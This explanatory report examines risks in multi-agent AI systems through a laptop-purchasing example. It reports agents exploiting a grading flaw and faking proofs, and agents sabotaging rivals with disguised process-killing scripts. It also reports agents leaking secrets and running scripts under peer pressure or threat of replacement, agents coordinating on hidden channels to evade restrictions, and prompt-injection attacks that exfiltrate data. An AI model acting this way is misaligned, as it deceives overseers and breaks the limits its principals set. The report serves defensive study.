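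These examples concern choices rather than mistakes that a checker overlooked. Copies of one model also don't behave identically. Wang and Mannby found that the two results disagreed in 13.0% of 3,652 pairs of repeated runs. Asking the same model again can therefore catch an occasional mistake, but is much less likely to expose one the model makes consistently.

Using a different model for the checker helps with some errors. Opus 5 accepted the forged correction notice for 31 facts and GPT-5.6 Sol for 172, so Opus 5 was right on at least 141 facts that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong. But both models accepted almost every forgery that had no giveaways. Models from different developers can also share weaknesses to injection. The most effective prompt that Lupinacci and colleagues sent through another agent worked on all 18 models in their study.

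Checking work with a different model is of little use if that model sees the same evidence. In another of Wang and Mannby's experiments, an attacker misled a worker, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that combines others' results. Five models from three developers served as the aggregator. They made no errors when the worker was honest, but when it was wrong they repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. They had little chance of catching the error, because the facts were fictional and they had only the worker's report. Given the original source, the same models made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were still wrong.

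An independent checker therefore needs to gather the evidence itself. The agent checking the laptop shortlist should open the seller's page or, better, look up the model number on the manufacturer's site, so that it doesn't rely on what the seller wrote. It should do this before it sees the research agent's answer. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes approval agents that treat another agent's confidence score as independent validation. It also describes an attack that injects instructions into both a worker and its auditor, so that the auditor approves whatever the worker produces. Even without an attacker, agents that see each other's views may converge under peer pressure.

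None of these experiments directly measures how often a worker and a checker from different developers make the same mistake in ordinary work. A firm would need this figure to fill in the table above. As with its delivery inspectors, the firm could estimate it by planting known errors, including mistakes its worker model has made.

Some checks don't need a model. Software can compare an invoice with the purchase order, and a technician can open the first delivered laptop and read the label on the memory. But when a supplier's agent writes that another buyer wants the last 50 machines, the negotiation agent may have no other source to check the claim against and only a few minutes to reply.

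## Negotiating and sharing information with agents that serve someone else

The claim about another buyer could be true, mistaken or a bluff. The supplier's agent works for the supplier, which gains from a higher price in all three cases. The agent's questions also call for caution, because telling it how much the firm can spend would help it raise the price. Giving the research agent the same information would help the firm's agents do their job.

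### What a disclosed limit costs

Suppose the firm would pay up to $1,000 a laptop and the supplier would accept $800. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so they have $200 per laptop to divide, or $10,000 for an order of 50. An even split means a price of $900 and a gain of $5,000 each. If the negotiation agent reveals its limit and the supplier's agent doesn't, the supplier can ask for $1,000 and refuse to go lower. The firm then pays $5,000 more than under an even split and gains nothing from the deal. The loss may go unnoticed, because the order is within budget and the supplier is genuine.

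Complete secrecy isn't possible either. The supplier needs to know the memory size and delivery date before it can quote, and an early delivery date suggests that the firm is in a hurry. A buyer that raises its offer from $850 to $980 also reveals that it can pay far more than $850, even if it never states a limit.

The bluff about another buyer can be handled with a little arithmetic. Suppose the supplier's agent offers $960 if the firm accepts at once. The firm expects to pay $900 if it waits and the claim is false, or $1,000 elsewhere if the claim is true. If r is the chance that the claim is true, the expected price of waiting is

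900 + 100r

This exceeds $960 only when r is above 60%. If a second supplier has given the firm a written quote of $940 for the same machine, waiting costs at most $940, so the firm should refuse $960 even if it is certain that the other buyer exists. The second quote protects the firm better than trying to judge the supplier's honesty.

A model may not use a strong bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested this with several versions of a house sale that varied the balance of power. In one, the buyer had a target of $225,000, a ceiling of $235,000, a family eager to move and no other house to consider. GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini still consistently settled around $225,000 when they had no description of the house. These are older, small models, but the result is a reason to be careful with target prices. An agent told to aim for $900 might stop there when $840 was available.

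### When one side has a stronger model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents of unequal capability by having them trade real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a $100 budget and an agent. The agents then traded in four parallel markets without consulting anyone. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees later exchanged the goods traded in one of the Opus-only markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

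Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus agents earned $2.68 more on average as sellers and paid $2.45 less on average as buyers. These differences were about 12% to 13% of the mean price of $20.05. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller.

The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Some may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars, but a firm can't rely on its manager to recognise a poor price from the finished deal.

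Other experiments support part of this result. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models bargained better as both buyers and sellers in consumer sales, and that the seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that a stronger model usually does better against a weaker one from the same developer, but not necessarily against one from another developer.

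Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product exchanged offers with a seller who did not, and each offer specified a quantity and a total payment. They compared the results with the game's equilibrium, the outcome predicted in theory for rational parties who learn from each other's offers.

The table converts the buyer's share of the joint gain into a price in the laptop example. A share of s gives a price of $1,000 − $200s. These prices only give a sense of scale, because the original game had different contracts and uncertainties.

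| Buyer and seller | Buyer's share | Equivalent laptop price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on both sides | 40% | $920 |
| Google models on both sides | 50% | $900 |
| Alibaba's Qwen models on both sides | 70% | $860 |
| GPT-5.2 buying from GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | $924 |
| GPT-5-mini buying from GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | $930 |
| Google's strongest model buying from other developers' strongest | 67% | $866 |
| Other developers' strongest models buying from Qwen's strongest | 73% | $854 |

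Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini as the buyer would cost the firm about $270 on 50 laptops, while the difference between typical OpenAI and Qwen outcomes would be $3,000. Qwen's strongest model was capable by other measures but the weakest seller against other developers' models, so general benchmark scores are a poor guide to choosing a negotiator. The firm should test candidates in the role they will play, against several opponents.

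Model strength mattered more for avoiding outright mistakes. In 19.2% of negotiations with the weakest tier of models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. Nearly all negotiations ended in agreement, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. Under the study's assumptions about the cost of delay, the extra rounds reduced the possible gain by 21% to 34%.

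Studies differ on how much an agent's instructions affect bargaining. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, once the analysis accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the level of patience each agent was instructed to have was by far the strongest influence on how the two sides divided the gain. These results are compatible because patience affected the agents' payoffs and both sides knew each other's level, while an aggressive tone changed neither side's payoffs. A real supplier would have no reason to believe a buyer's agent that merely said it could wait.

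### Choosing among many sellers

A firm with four suppliers can use competition to get a better price if the suppliers' agents don't collude and its own agent compares their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents do this. In its simulated market, built at Microsoft, customers' agents searched for businesses, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating, and an order missing even one of them was worth nothing.

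When the market gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do.

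The agents also strongly preferred whichever business made an offer first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the agent chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. A supplier that knew about this bias would have more reason to reply quickly than to lower its price, though these percentages don't measure how much money the bias costs.

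False advertising also misled some models. Bansal and colleagues had businesses claim invented awards, fake customer reviews or health scares at competitors. In other tests, the businesses planted instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models paid more to businesses that made false claims, and often sent all their payments to businesses that planted instructions.

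These models are all at least a year old. Newer ones may compare offers more carefully, but the firm doesn't have to rely on that. Its software could hold every quote until a fixed time, discard those that don't meet the specification, and give the negotiation agent a short list in random order. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but it would remove the advantage of replying first.

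### Private data in a negotiation

A negotiation agent has to know some facts that it shouldn't repeat. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) contains 200 negotiations among three to seven agents in which private information affects what each agent can accept. In one, energy companies and officials discuss a renewable power project, and a commissioner has to conceal a planned data centre that would raise demand by 15%. In a run with GPT-5, the commissioner's agent privately told another agent that a new "mega project" was coming.

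Juneja and colleagues ran the negotiations with and without an explicit list of facts to protect and penalties for disclosing them. A separate model judged whether a reader of the conversation could infer each private fact, fully or in part.

| Model | Facts leaked without explicit instructions | Facts leaked with explicit instructions | Leaked in full with explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
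| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

Telling the agents what to protect reduced leaks by about 4 to 10 percentage points. Most of the remaining leaks were hints, which a filter for exact words or figures would miss. For example, an agent that writes "we have some room above $950" reveals that the supplier can hold out for more than $950, even though it hasn't stated its limit.

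Leaking secrets didn't reliably lead to agreement. With explicit instructions, GPT-4 agents reached consensus in 9.2% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Pro agents in 6.6%, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick agents never did. But proposals tended to satisfy more of the task's requirements when agents leaked more. *PiSAs* (2026), a later benchmark, suggests caution about this trade-off because MAGPIE makes every scenario solvable once the secrets are known, so withholding them obstructs a deal by design. MAGPIE also attaches a penalty to each secret instead of specifying who could properly receive it. In the laptop purchase, the supplier should learn the delivery address and the payment agent should learn the agreed price, but neither needs the firm's maximum.

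Facts can also spread too widely inside the firm before any supplier asks for them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined 4,979 runs of health, finance, legal and corporate tasks, using five models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A typical task came with 29 private facts but required only three. In systems with a coordinating agent and workers, the final answer disclosed an unnecessary private fact in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for a single agent. But messages between the agents disclosed one in 68.8% of runs. Checking only the final answers would have missed a leak in 41.7% of the multi-agent runs, about three-fifths of those that had one.

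El Yagoubi and colleagues count a message between two agents of the same hospital as a leak if the recipient didn't need the data, even if no outsider has seen it. This strict definition is useful for planning a negotiation because each unnecessary copy gives another agent something to disclose. If the purchasing agent sends the whole budget file to the negotiation agent, a careless reply to a supplier can reveal the firm's plans for next year as well as its price limit.

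### Leaks despite access control

Access control usually protects such a file by letting only certain people or programs read it. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) showed how an outsider can get around access control without breaking it. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends email. Employees' identity numbers were in a private table that the database agent could read only when a user with permission was asking. The attacker had no permission but could place text in a public table.

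The attack began when an authorised user asked an ordinary question and the database agent came across the planted text. The agent read the private table with that user's authority and passed the numbers to the orchestrator, which had the email agent send them to the attacker. The database checked the right person's permission at every step, so this is another case of the confused deputy.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials per model, with ten attacks in two versions. When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in seven to nine queries, depending on the size of the database. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them once in 14 to 20 queries and GPT-4.1 once in 34 to 56. o4-mini leaked them only in the easier version, about once in 500 queries on the smallest database.

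Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked in the main test, but it occasionally did in a variant without an email agent, where the attack copied the private data into the public table. It also failed to protect the system when it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini read the database. The weaker model paraphrased the planted request, which hid signs of the attack that the orchestrator might otherwise have detected. The numbers leaked once in every six to 16 queries, depending on the version of the attack and the size of the database. Wang and Mannby found a similar weakness when a strong model relied on a cheaper one to read forged files.

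Even the lowest rate, one in 500, could matter in a busy office. If 100 authorised users each made one query a day that touched the planted text, there would be a leak about every five days. This estimate is pessimistic because most queries wouldn't touch the text. Naik and colleagues recommend checking data when it enters the system, monitoring each message between agents, and alerting a person to anything suspicious. They didn't measure how well these steps work.

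In the laptop purchase, the public table could be the comparison sheet, where the research agent pastes suppliers' product descriptions. The supplier can't open the firm's budget file, but the manager can. If the manager asks the purchasing agent to compare two offers, a sentence the supplier planted in its product description might lead the agents to use the manager's access to get the price limit from that file and email it to the supplier.

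### When agents have conflicting instructions

Bargaining assumes that both sides know they want different things. In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python backend, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript, and none of them knew at the start that the others had different goals. The company had seen similar behaviour in real use. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, the backend ran on a fourth, and each run lasted up to four hours.

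The sabotage that followed included disguise as well as force. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave a harmless-looking name to a script that killed rival processes.

Some runs ended in lockouts, some in truces, and some when all but one agent gave up. Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce 98% of the time. Agents that agreed a truce had worked out that their orders conflicted. They often apologised in notes attached to their code, removed the sabotage and asked for a person to intervene.

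In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter themselves with a contest. They converted the program to each language, compared the versions' performance and let the winner keep the backend. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, privately noted that such a contest would probably favour it, and looked for measures the others would accept as neutral. When Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned their users' instructions.

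### Whether such a truce serves the principals

Almost any truce is better for the users than four hours of sabotage, because it stops the damage and leaves a working program. A contest also has an advantage over a lockout, since it produces a reason for the choice that people can inspect.

But the 98% figure doesn't show whether users would have accepted the result, because Anthropic counted a run as a truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution, whether they stood down or used some other method. Agents that stand down and ask a person leave the choice to their users, while agents that hold a contest decide by a criterion the users didn't set. For example, the user who asked for Go may have wanted it because the staff already know the language, which a speed test wouldn't measure.

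The same problem could arise between two departments of the firm. Suppose finance tells its agent to buy the cheapest laptops, while engineering tells another agent to buy only machines with 32 gigabytes of memory. The agents could settle the conflict by agreeing to buy whichever model scores best on a public speed test. The purchase might be sensible, but neither department asked them to use that test, and finance might have preferred to delay the order.

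Agents should arguably be allowed to compromise, since people hire negotiators to avoid settling every detail themselves, and an agent that referred each disagreement back to its principal would be of little use. But in Anthropic's runs, the losing agents gave up the whole task, not just a detail of it. A principal could authorise a contest in advance and specify what it will measure and what the agent may concede. Without that authority, the agents should treat the result as a recommendation and leave the old program running until the users have seen it.

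### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits outside the model | A price of $1,020 or an order for 60 laptops | Paying $1,000 when $900 was available | Refuses a good deal just outside the limit |
| Minimal disclosure | Revealing facts that the agent never received | Hints in the agent's offers and questions | Slower talks, or no deal if the other side needed the fact |
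| Human approval of commitments | Unwanted purchases and concessions the agent had no authority to make | A poor price that looks fair | Delay, and careless approval if requests are frequent |
| Stopping when instructions conflict | Sabotage, and agents trading away their instructions | Conflicts that nobody detects | Work waits until someone answers |

Fixed limits are the easiest to justify. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, which for a laptop order only has to compare the price and quantity with the firm's limits. Stronger models rarely need the check, but it adds almost no work. But it would not prevent the $5,000 loss, because a price of $1,000 is within the limit.

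Minimal disclosure does reduce that loss. The firm could tell the negotiation agent that its limit is $920 and keep the real limit in software the agent can't read. If the agent then revealed its limit, the firm would pay $920 instead of $900, losing $1,000 over the order rather than $5,000. But if a supplier's minimum were $950, talks would stall until a person raised the agent's limit, and the supplier might sell elsewhere in the meantime.

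The same principle applies to the firm's other data. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' design, the software that connects agents to a data source labels the data it supplies, and unlabelled data can't leave the system by default. This keeps the budget file away from suppliers, but it can't stop hints in an email that the firm has to allow. The firm could prevent most of these hints by letting its agent send only numbers. Liang and Xu found that this raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini, worth about $940 on the laptop order, but favoured sellers with Google's two stronger models, so the firm would need to test the change with its own model. Numbers alone also can't settle questions about warranties.

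Human approval is most useful for errors that a person can recognise. An Anthropic employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He would presumably have refused it if the agent had asked, but he might not have noticed an excessive price. A manager who approves the laptop order should therefore see the final terms, the competing quotes and what the agent told the supplier. Bansal and colleagues also favour keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions, although they didn't test how well people catch agents' mistakes.

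A rule to stop when instructions conflict would have suited the three programming agents, but it puts the agents that follow it at a disadvantage if others can ignore it. In the runs that ended when all but one agent gave up, the agent that kept going got the backend. Whoever controls the server therefore has to enforce the pause, for example by letting only one agent at a time change the program and alerting a person when another asks to change it.

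## Keeping rule-breaking from spreading among peers

An agent that ignores a pause gets ahead of the agents that obey it, and they may then start ignoring it too. Misconduct can spread this way without any attacker, even among agents that all belong to one firm.

Suppose the laptop purchase went well and the firm now runs 40 purchasing agents, one for each office. They share a message board and a library of completed orders, and the firm requires each agent to get two quotes before buying anything. One agent can't find a second seller and discovers that the ordering system will accept the same quote pasted into both fields.

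Some of the other 39 agents may find that order in the library and imitate it. Closing the library would prevent this, but agents may still take the shortcut for other reasons. Some may adopt it because another agent recommends it and they were trained to defer to other agents. The rest may take it without ever hearing of it, because they run on the same model and react to the same obstacle in the same way.

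### Following a peer's example

*AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa) describes a 2026 experiment in which the security company Check Point tested whether AI agents imitate their peers. The researchers placed an agent in a simulated finance team and told it not to open a certain folder. The agent had to write a report that required a file from that folder, so it could obey only by saying it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers wrote all the updates, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times while changing one thing at a time. They also adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule roughly half the time, leaving room for peer influence to raise or lower that rate.

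| Series | What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and single reversal | Nothing to encourage a violation | 33% |
| | Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% |
| | Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% |
| | Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% |
| | One agreed to obey, then opened the folder | 48% |
| Main experiment | None reversed | 44% |
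| | Four reversed | 74% |
| | Eight reversed | 98% |

All three arguments backfired. The agent answered one by calling the rule "categorical". The teammates who reversed themselves first posted that they would obey the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reason and didn't ask the agent to do the same.

Knowing that others had broken the rule can't be the whole explanation, because the teammates who insisted that the restriction no longer applied also claimed that several of them had read the file. Laurmaa suggests that agents take a teammate's change of mind as a sign of new information, but more easily recognise pressure from a teammate that argues for a violation from the start. Testing this would require teammates that silently open the folder without ever having promised not to, a condition that Laurmaa doesn't report.

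The later reversals reduced compliance proportionally more. The first four cut the share of runs in which the agent obeyed by about half, from 56% to 26%. The next four cut it by more than nine-tenths, from 26% to 2%. A group may therefore seem to tolerate a few rule-breakers and then quickly stop complying.

The experiment used one model in one scenario, so 98% is not an estimate of what would happen in a real finance team. The teammates were also scripted, which is a simplification, although in a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule had as much influence as the scripted ones. Check Point sells software that controls what agents may do, and the write-up recommends it.

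A larger study at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and other institutions gives some independent support. According to Song (2026), in the newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*, the researchers compared six recent models on 3,360 tasks set in 16 simulated workplaces. Some workplaces included a peer that advised skipping a safety procedure, a stored memory of past exceptions, or a superior's order to act now and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of tasks with none of these factors, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three. These combined figures don't show how much the peer's advice contributed. A peer's advice may also work differently when a superior's order or a precedent supports it, which could explain why arguments alone failed in Check Point's test.

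More capable models may be no less prone to conform. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* summarises work by De Marzo and colleagues, who found that the majority's influence weakens in most models as a group grows, but that the strongest models reached agreement even in groups of more than a thousand. The work measured consensus in general, not rule-breaking.

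### What agents give up for help

AE Studio, an AI company, tested whether agents would break a rule in exchange for help. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping a token secret. A forum of 24 other agents held the solution, but an agent had to post the token and run a setup script to get in. In 181 trials, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

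These trials resemble an attack, since a real forum that demanded secrets would presumably be run by someone trying to steal them. They are still relevant to peer influence because the agents broke an explicit instruction for the sake of their own task. The forum had something the agents needed, whereas Check Point's teammates mostly just gave reasons.

Pressure from the principal made agents more likely to run the script. When the researchers told them that this was their last attempt and that they would be replaced if they failed, 34% ran it, compared with 19% without the threat. Results also varied widely by model. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, though with that sample size its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 leaked most of the secrets.

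HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* adds that the providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the comparison between models is incomplete. It also describes 49 runs in which the researchers didn't mention the forum. Agents opened the forum in 80% of these runs and signed up in 59%, but only three posted the token and five ran the script. Most agents that went looking for help therefore stopped before breaking the rule.

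### Deference learned in training

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, after roughly 1,200 agents had made contact with one another, Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes that sub-agent training, in which a model learns to carry out tasks assigned by an orchestrator, played an important part in making its agents defer to others.

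OpenAI also trains models for roles other than subordinate. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* cites OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another and encourages them to achieve objectives together.

The connection between this training and misconduct is plausible but unproven. Anderson cites no comparison between otherwise identical models with and without sub-agent training. He also points out that agents may be more open to a peer's bad example if they were already looking for a way to cheat. In that case, peer influence would look stronger than it was.

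If the explanation is right, a sub-agent's learned habit of accepting work from other agents makes it both useful and vulnerable. The payment agent should carry out a task from the purchasing agent but treat a similar request from the research agent only as information. A model with this habit may not distinguish between the two. The firm can't retrain a rented model, but it can have its software reject any assignment that doesn't come from the agent's orchestrator.

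Training agents to resist each other can create other problems. Anderson describes a Claude model that Anthropic had trained partly to withstand adversarial agents. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, the model lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic left this training and some business-specific training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Because Anthropic removed both at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

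### Identical models

Agents can also behave alike without influencing each other. In Anthropic's software project, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same branch name. In a writing workshop where Anthropic gave agents no guidance on subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

The same tendency that harmlessly repeats a title can also overload a system. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no means of coordinating. Each agent tried to get its jobs through by having background programs send requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

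Anthropic saw a similar result in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Whether the firm's 40 purchasing agents behave independently or identically affects the worst case more than the average. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of responding to a difficult order by pasting the same quote twice. The firm should expect two violations on average in either case. If the agents behave independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one breaks the rule, which gives the firm an early warning, and almost no chance that they all do. If they behave identically, there is a 5% chance that all 40 break the rule and a 95% chance that none do, so a clean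 record would be weak evidence that the rule is working.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. But a shared environment can reduce that variety. Anderson warns that one feature of a widely used website or code repository could trigger the same failure in every agent that encounters it.

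### DeepMind's 100 research agents

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which followed a group of agents as some started to cheat and others tried to stop them. Clark (2026) describes the set-up in *Import AI 472*. One hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. They could write on a public board or send private messages. Whenever the grading software accepted a proof, the platform added it to a library that every agent could read. Each agent's instructions prohibited cheating and warned that it would earn no credit.

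The agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the grading software that let it pass off worthless proofs as valid. The group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in the next 27 minutes. The method spread first through the library and later through private messages.

Nine agents used the flaw readily, and five more refused at first but then gave in. Another 24 refused and tried to do something about it. The other 62 never noticed the flaw because the problems ran out so quickly. Although more agents objected than cheated, the 14 that cheated were enough to spoil the results for the whole group.

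The agents that gave in to cheating left some record of why. They had seen false proofs enter the library without any penalty, and at least one concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff. The contest rules also rewarded cheating, because only the first agent to submit an accepted proof got credit for a problem. An honest agent could get nothing for its work if another agent cheated first, with a fraction of the effort.

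The objectors were resourceful but had little power. One audited the library, warned three peers, filed formal complaints and announced that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored order. Another confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left. Several agents, including some that had cheated, sent the organisers proposals for fixing the grading software. But nobody read the complaints during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

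DeepMind set out to observe collaboration, not to measure cheating, so the study has no comparison runs with different channels or rules. All 100 agents used the same model, and one guessed that the problems were a test of its conduct, which may have affected its behavior. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the pattern recurred in independent runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

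### Removing the opportunity and the reward

In Check Point's main experiment, the agent opened the prohibited folder 44% of the time even when no teammate changed its mind. The written rule was already weak before any peer weakened it further, so Laurmaa's first recommendation is to enforce access outside the model. If the system denies the agent access to the folder, the agent can't open it, whatever its teammates do. Similarly, the firm's ordering system could reject an order when both quotes come from the same seller.

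DeepMind's grading software was also a check outside the model, and an agent found a way around it. The researchers argue that fixing each flaw leads to a contest in which the exploiters are faster and more persistent. This objection is stronger for mathematical proofs, which can take many forms, than for a folder that is either open or closed. The firm should still fix what it can, but it can't assume its checks are complete.

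A firm can also give agents less reason to look for flaws. In DeepMind's contest, crediting only the first agent to finish put honest agents at a disadvantage, and the threat of replacement made AE Studio's agents more willing to run the script. A firm that ranks its purchasing agents by speed, or tells them that slow ones will be replaced, may get similar results. Announcing a penalty but never applying it could also do harm, because agents may take the first unpunished violation as evidence that the rule isn't serious.

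### Isolating the agents

Limiting who sees a violation can keep imitation from growing. Let *n* be the number of agents that see each violation and *q* the chance that one of them copies it. Each rule-breaker then leads to an average of

R = nq

further rule-breakers. When R is below 1, the spread dies out after an average of about 1/(1 − R) agents, including the one that started it. When R is above 1, it can reach much of the group.

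If all 40 purchasing agents use one library and the chance of copying, *q*, is 5%, R is 39 × 0.05, or about 2. If the firm splits them into five groups of eight, each with its own library, R falls to 0.35, and a violation reaches about 1.5 agents on average. These figures assume that *q* stays constant, but in Check Point's experiment *q* rose as more teammates reversed, so the formula probably understates the danger in a large group.

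Isolating agents does not stop them from behaving identically, and it could rule out the shared forum that Anthropic suggests for preventing overloads like the one in the job queue.

Keeping agents from communicating can also mean the firm loses useful work. In an Anthropic test, 45 agents running Mythos Preview shared a forum while they searched open-source software for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21 using about a quarter as much text. About half of the forum group's flaws were in parts of the software that the independent agents had not been told to search, and the two methods were about equally efficient in the parts that both searched. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using either one alone would have missed flaws that the other found.

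Agents may not stay isolated, either. Clark describes OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the internet but found a way to write about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and shared techniques for getting around their restrictions. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs while the UK AI Security Institute was testing them. A firm that closes its message board should also check every other place its agents can write.

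### Open channels that someone watches

DeepMind's researchers draw the opposite lesson from such incidents. According to The Indian Express, they argue that depriving agents of legitimate channels only encourages them to create hidden ones, so developers should give them attractive, structured channels that people can monitor. Open channels also let the objectors discover the false proofs and warn others.

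But DeepMind's agents already had legitimate channels, and the cheating spread through them. The agents that learned the method from the library might never have found it themselves. According to The Next Web's account of the paper, cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit. Some cheating would probably have happened without communication, since the first agent found the flaw alone and could perhaps have submitted many false proofs without help. But fewer agents might have cheated, and there were no comparison runs to check this. The study also didn't test whether monitoring the channels would help, because nobody was monitoring them.

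A firm can restrict some channels and leave others open. DeepMind's library did the most damage because it automatically published whatever the grading software accepted, so a way to exploit one flaw in that software became an example for every agent. The firm could keep the message board open but hold completed orders back from the library until they pass a separate check. Honest agents would learn from each other more slowly, and the agent that found the shortcut could keep using it, but the others would be less likely to copy it.

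Whoever watches the channels needs to look for changes across the group. Laurmaa recommends a review whenever several agents abandon the same restriction within a short period, even if each message seems harmless. People may be too slow to do this alone. A supervisor who read DeepMind's message board once an hour could have missed the entire 27 minutes. Software should therefore be able to pause the work and then call a person.

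Anderson recommends that any model used as a monitor come from a different family than the agents, so that it is less likely to fail in the same way. He also warns developers against relying on a monitor to train the behaviour away. If misconduct still earns a high reward, the agents may learn to do it more subtly.

### Mixing models

The same reasoning supports using several models for the agents themselves, much as a checker from another developer catches some errors that a worker repeats. Suppose the firm runs 20 of its purchasing agents on one model and 20 on another, and each model independently has a 5% chance of making all its agents break the rule. The chance that all 40 break it falls from 5% to 0.25%, but the chance that at least 20 break it rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the expected number of violations is still two. Failures become more frequent but smaller, and the smaller ones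 are easier to notice because half the agents still follow the rule.

Mixing models works only if the second model is about as reliable as the first. In AE Studio's trials, replacing half of a group of GPT-6.1-Sol agents with DeepSeek V4 Flash would have added variety but also many leaks. The two groups of agents also must not influence each other. Twenty agents that abandon a rule in public could strongly influence the rest, and Check Point tested only one model, so its results don't show whether a different model would resist. A firm that mixes models should probably give each model its own library.

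### Giving agents somewhere to report

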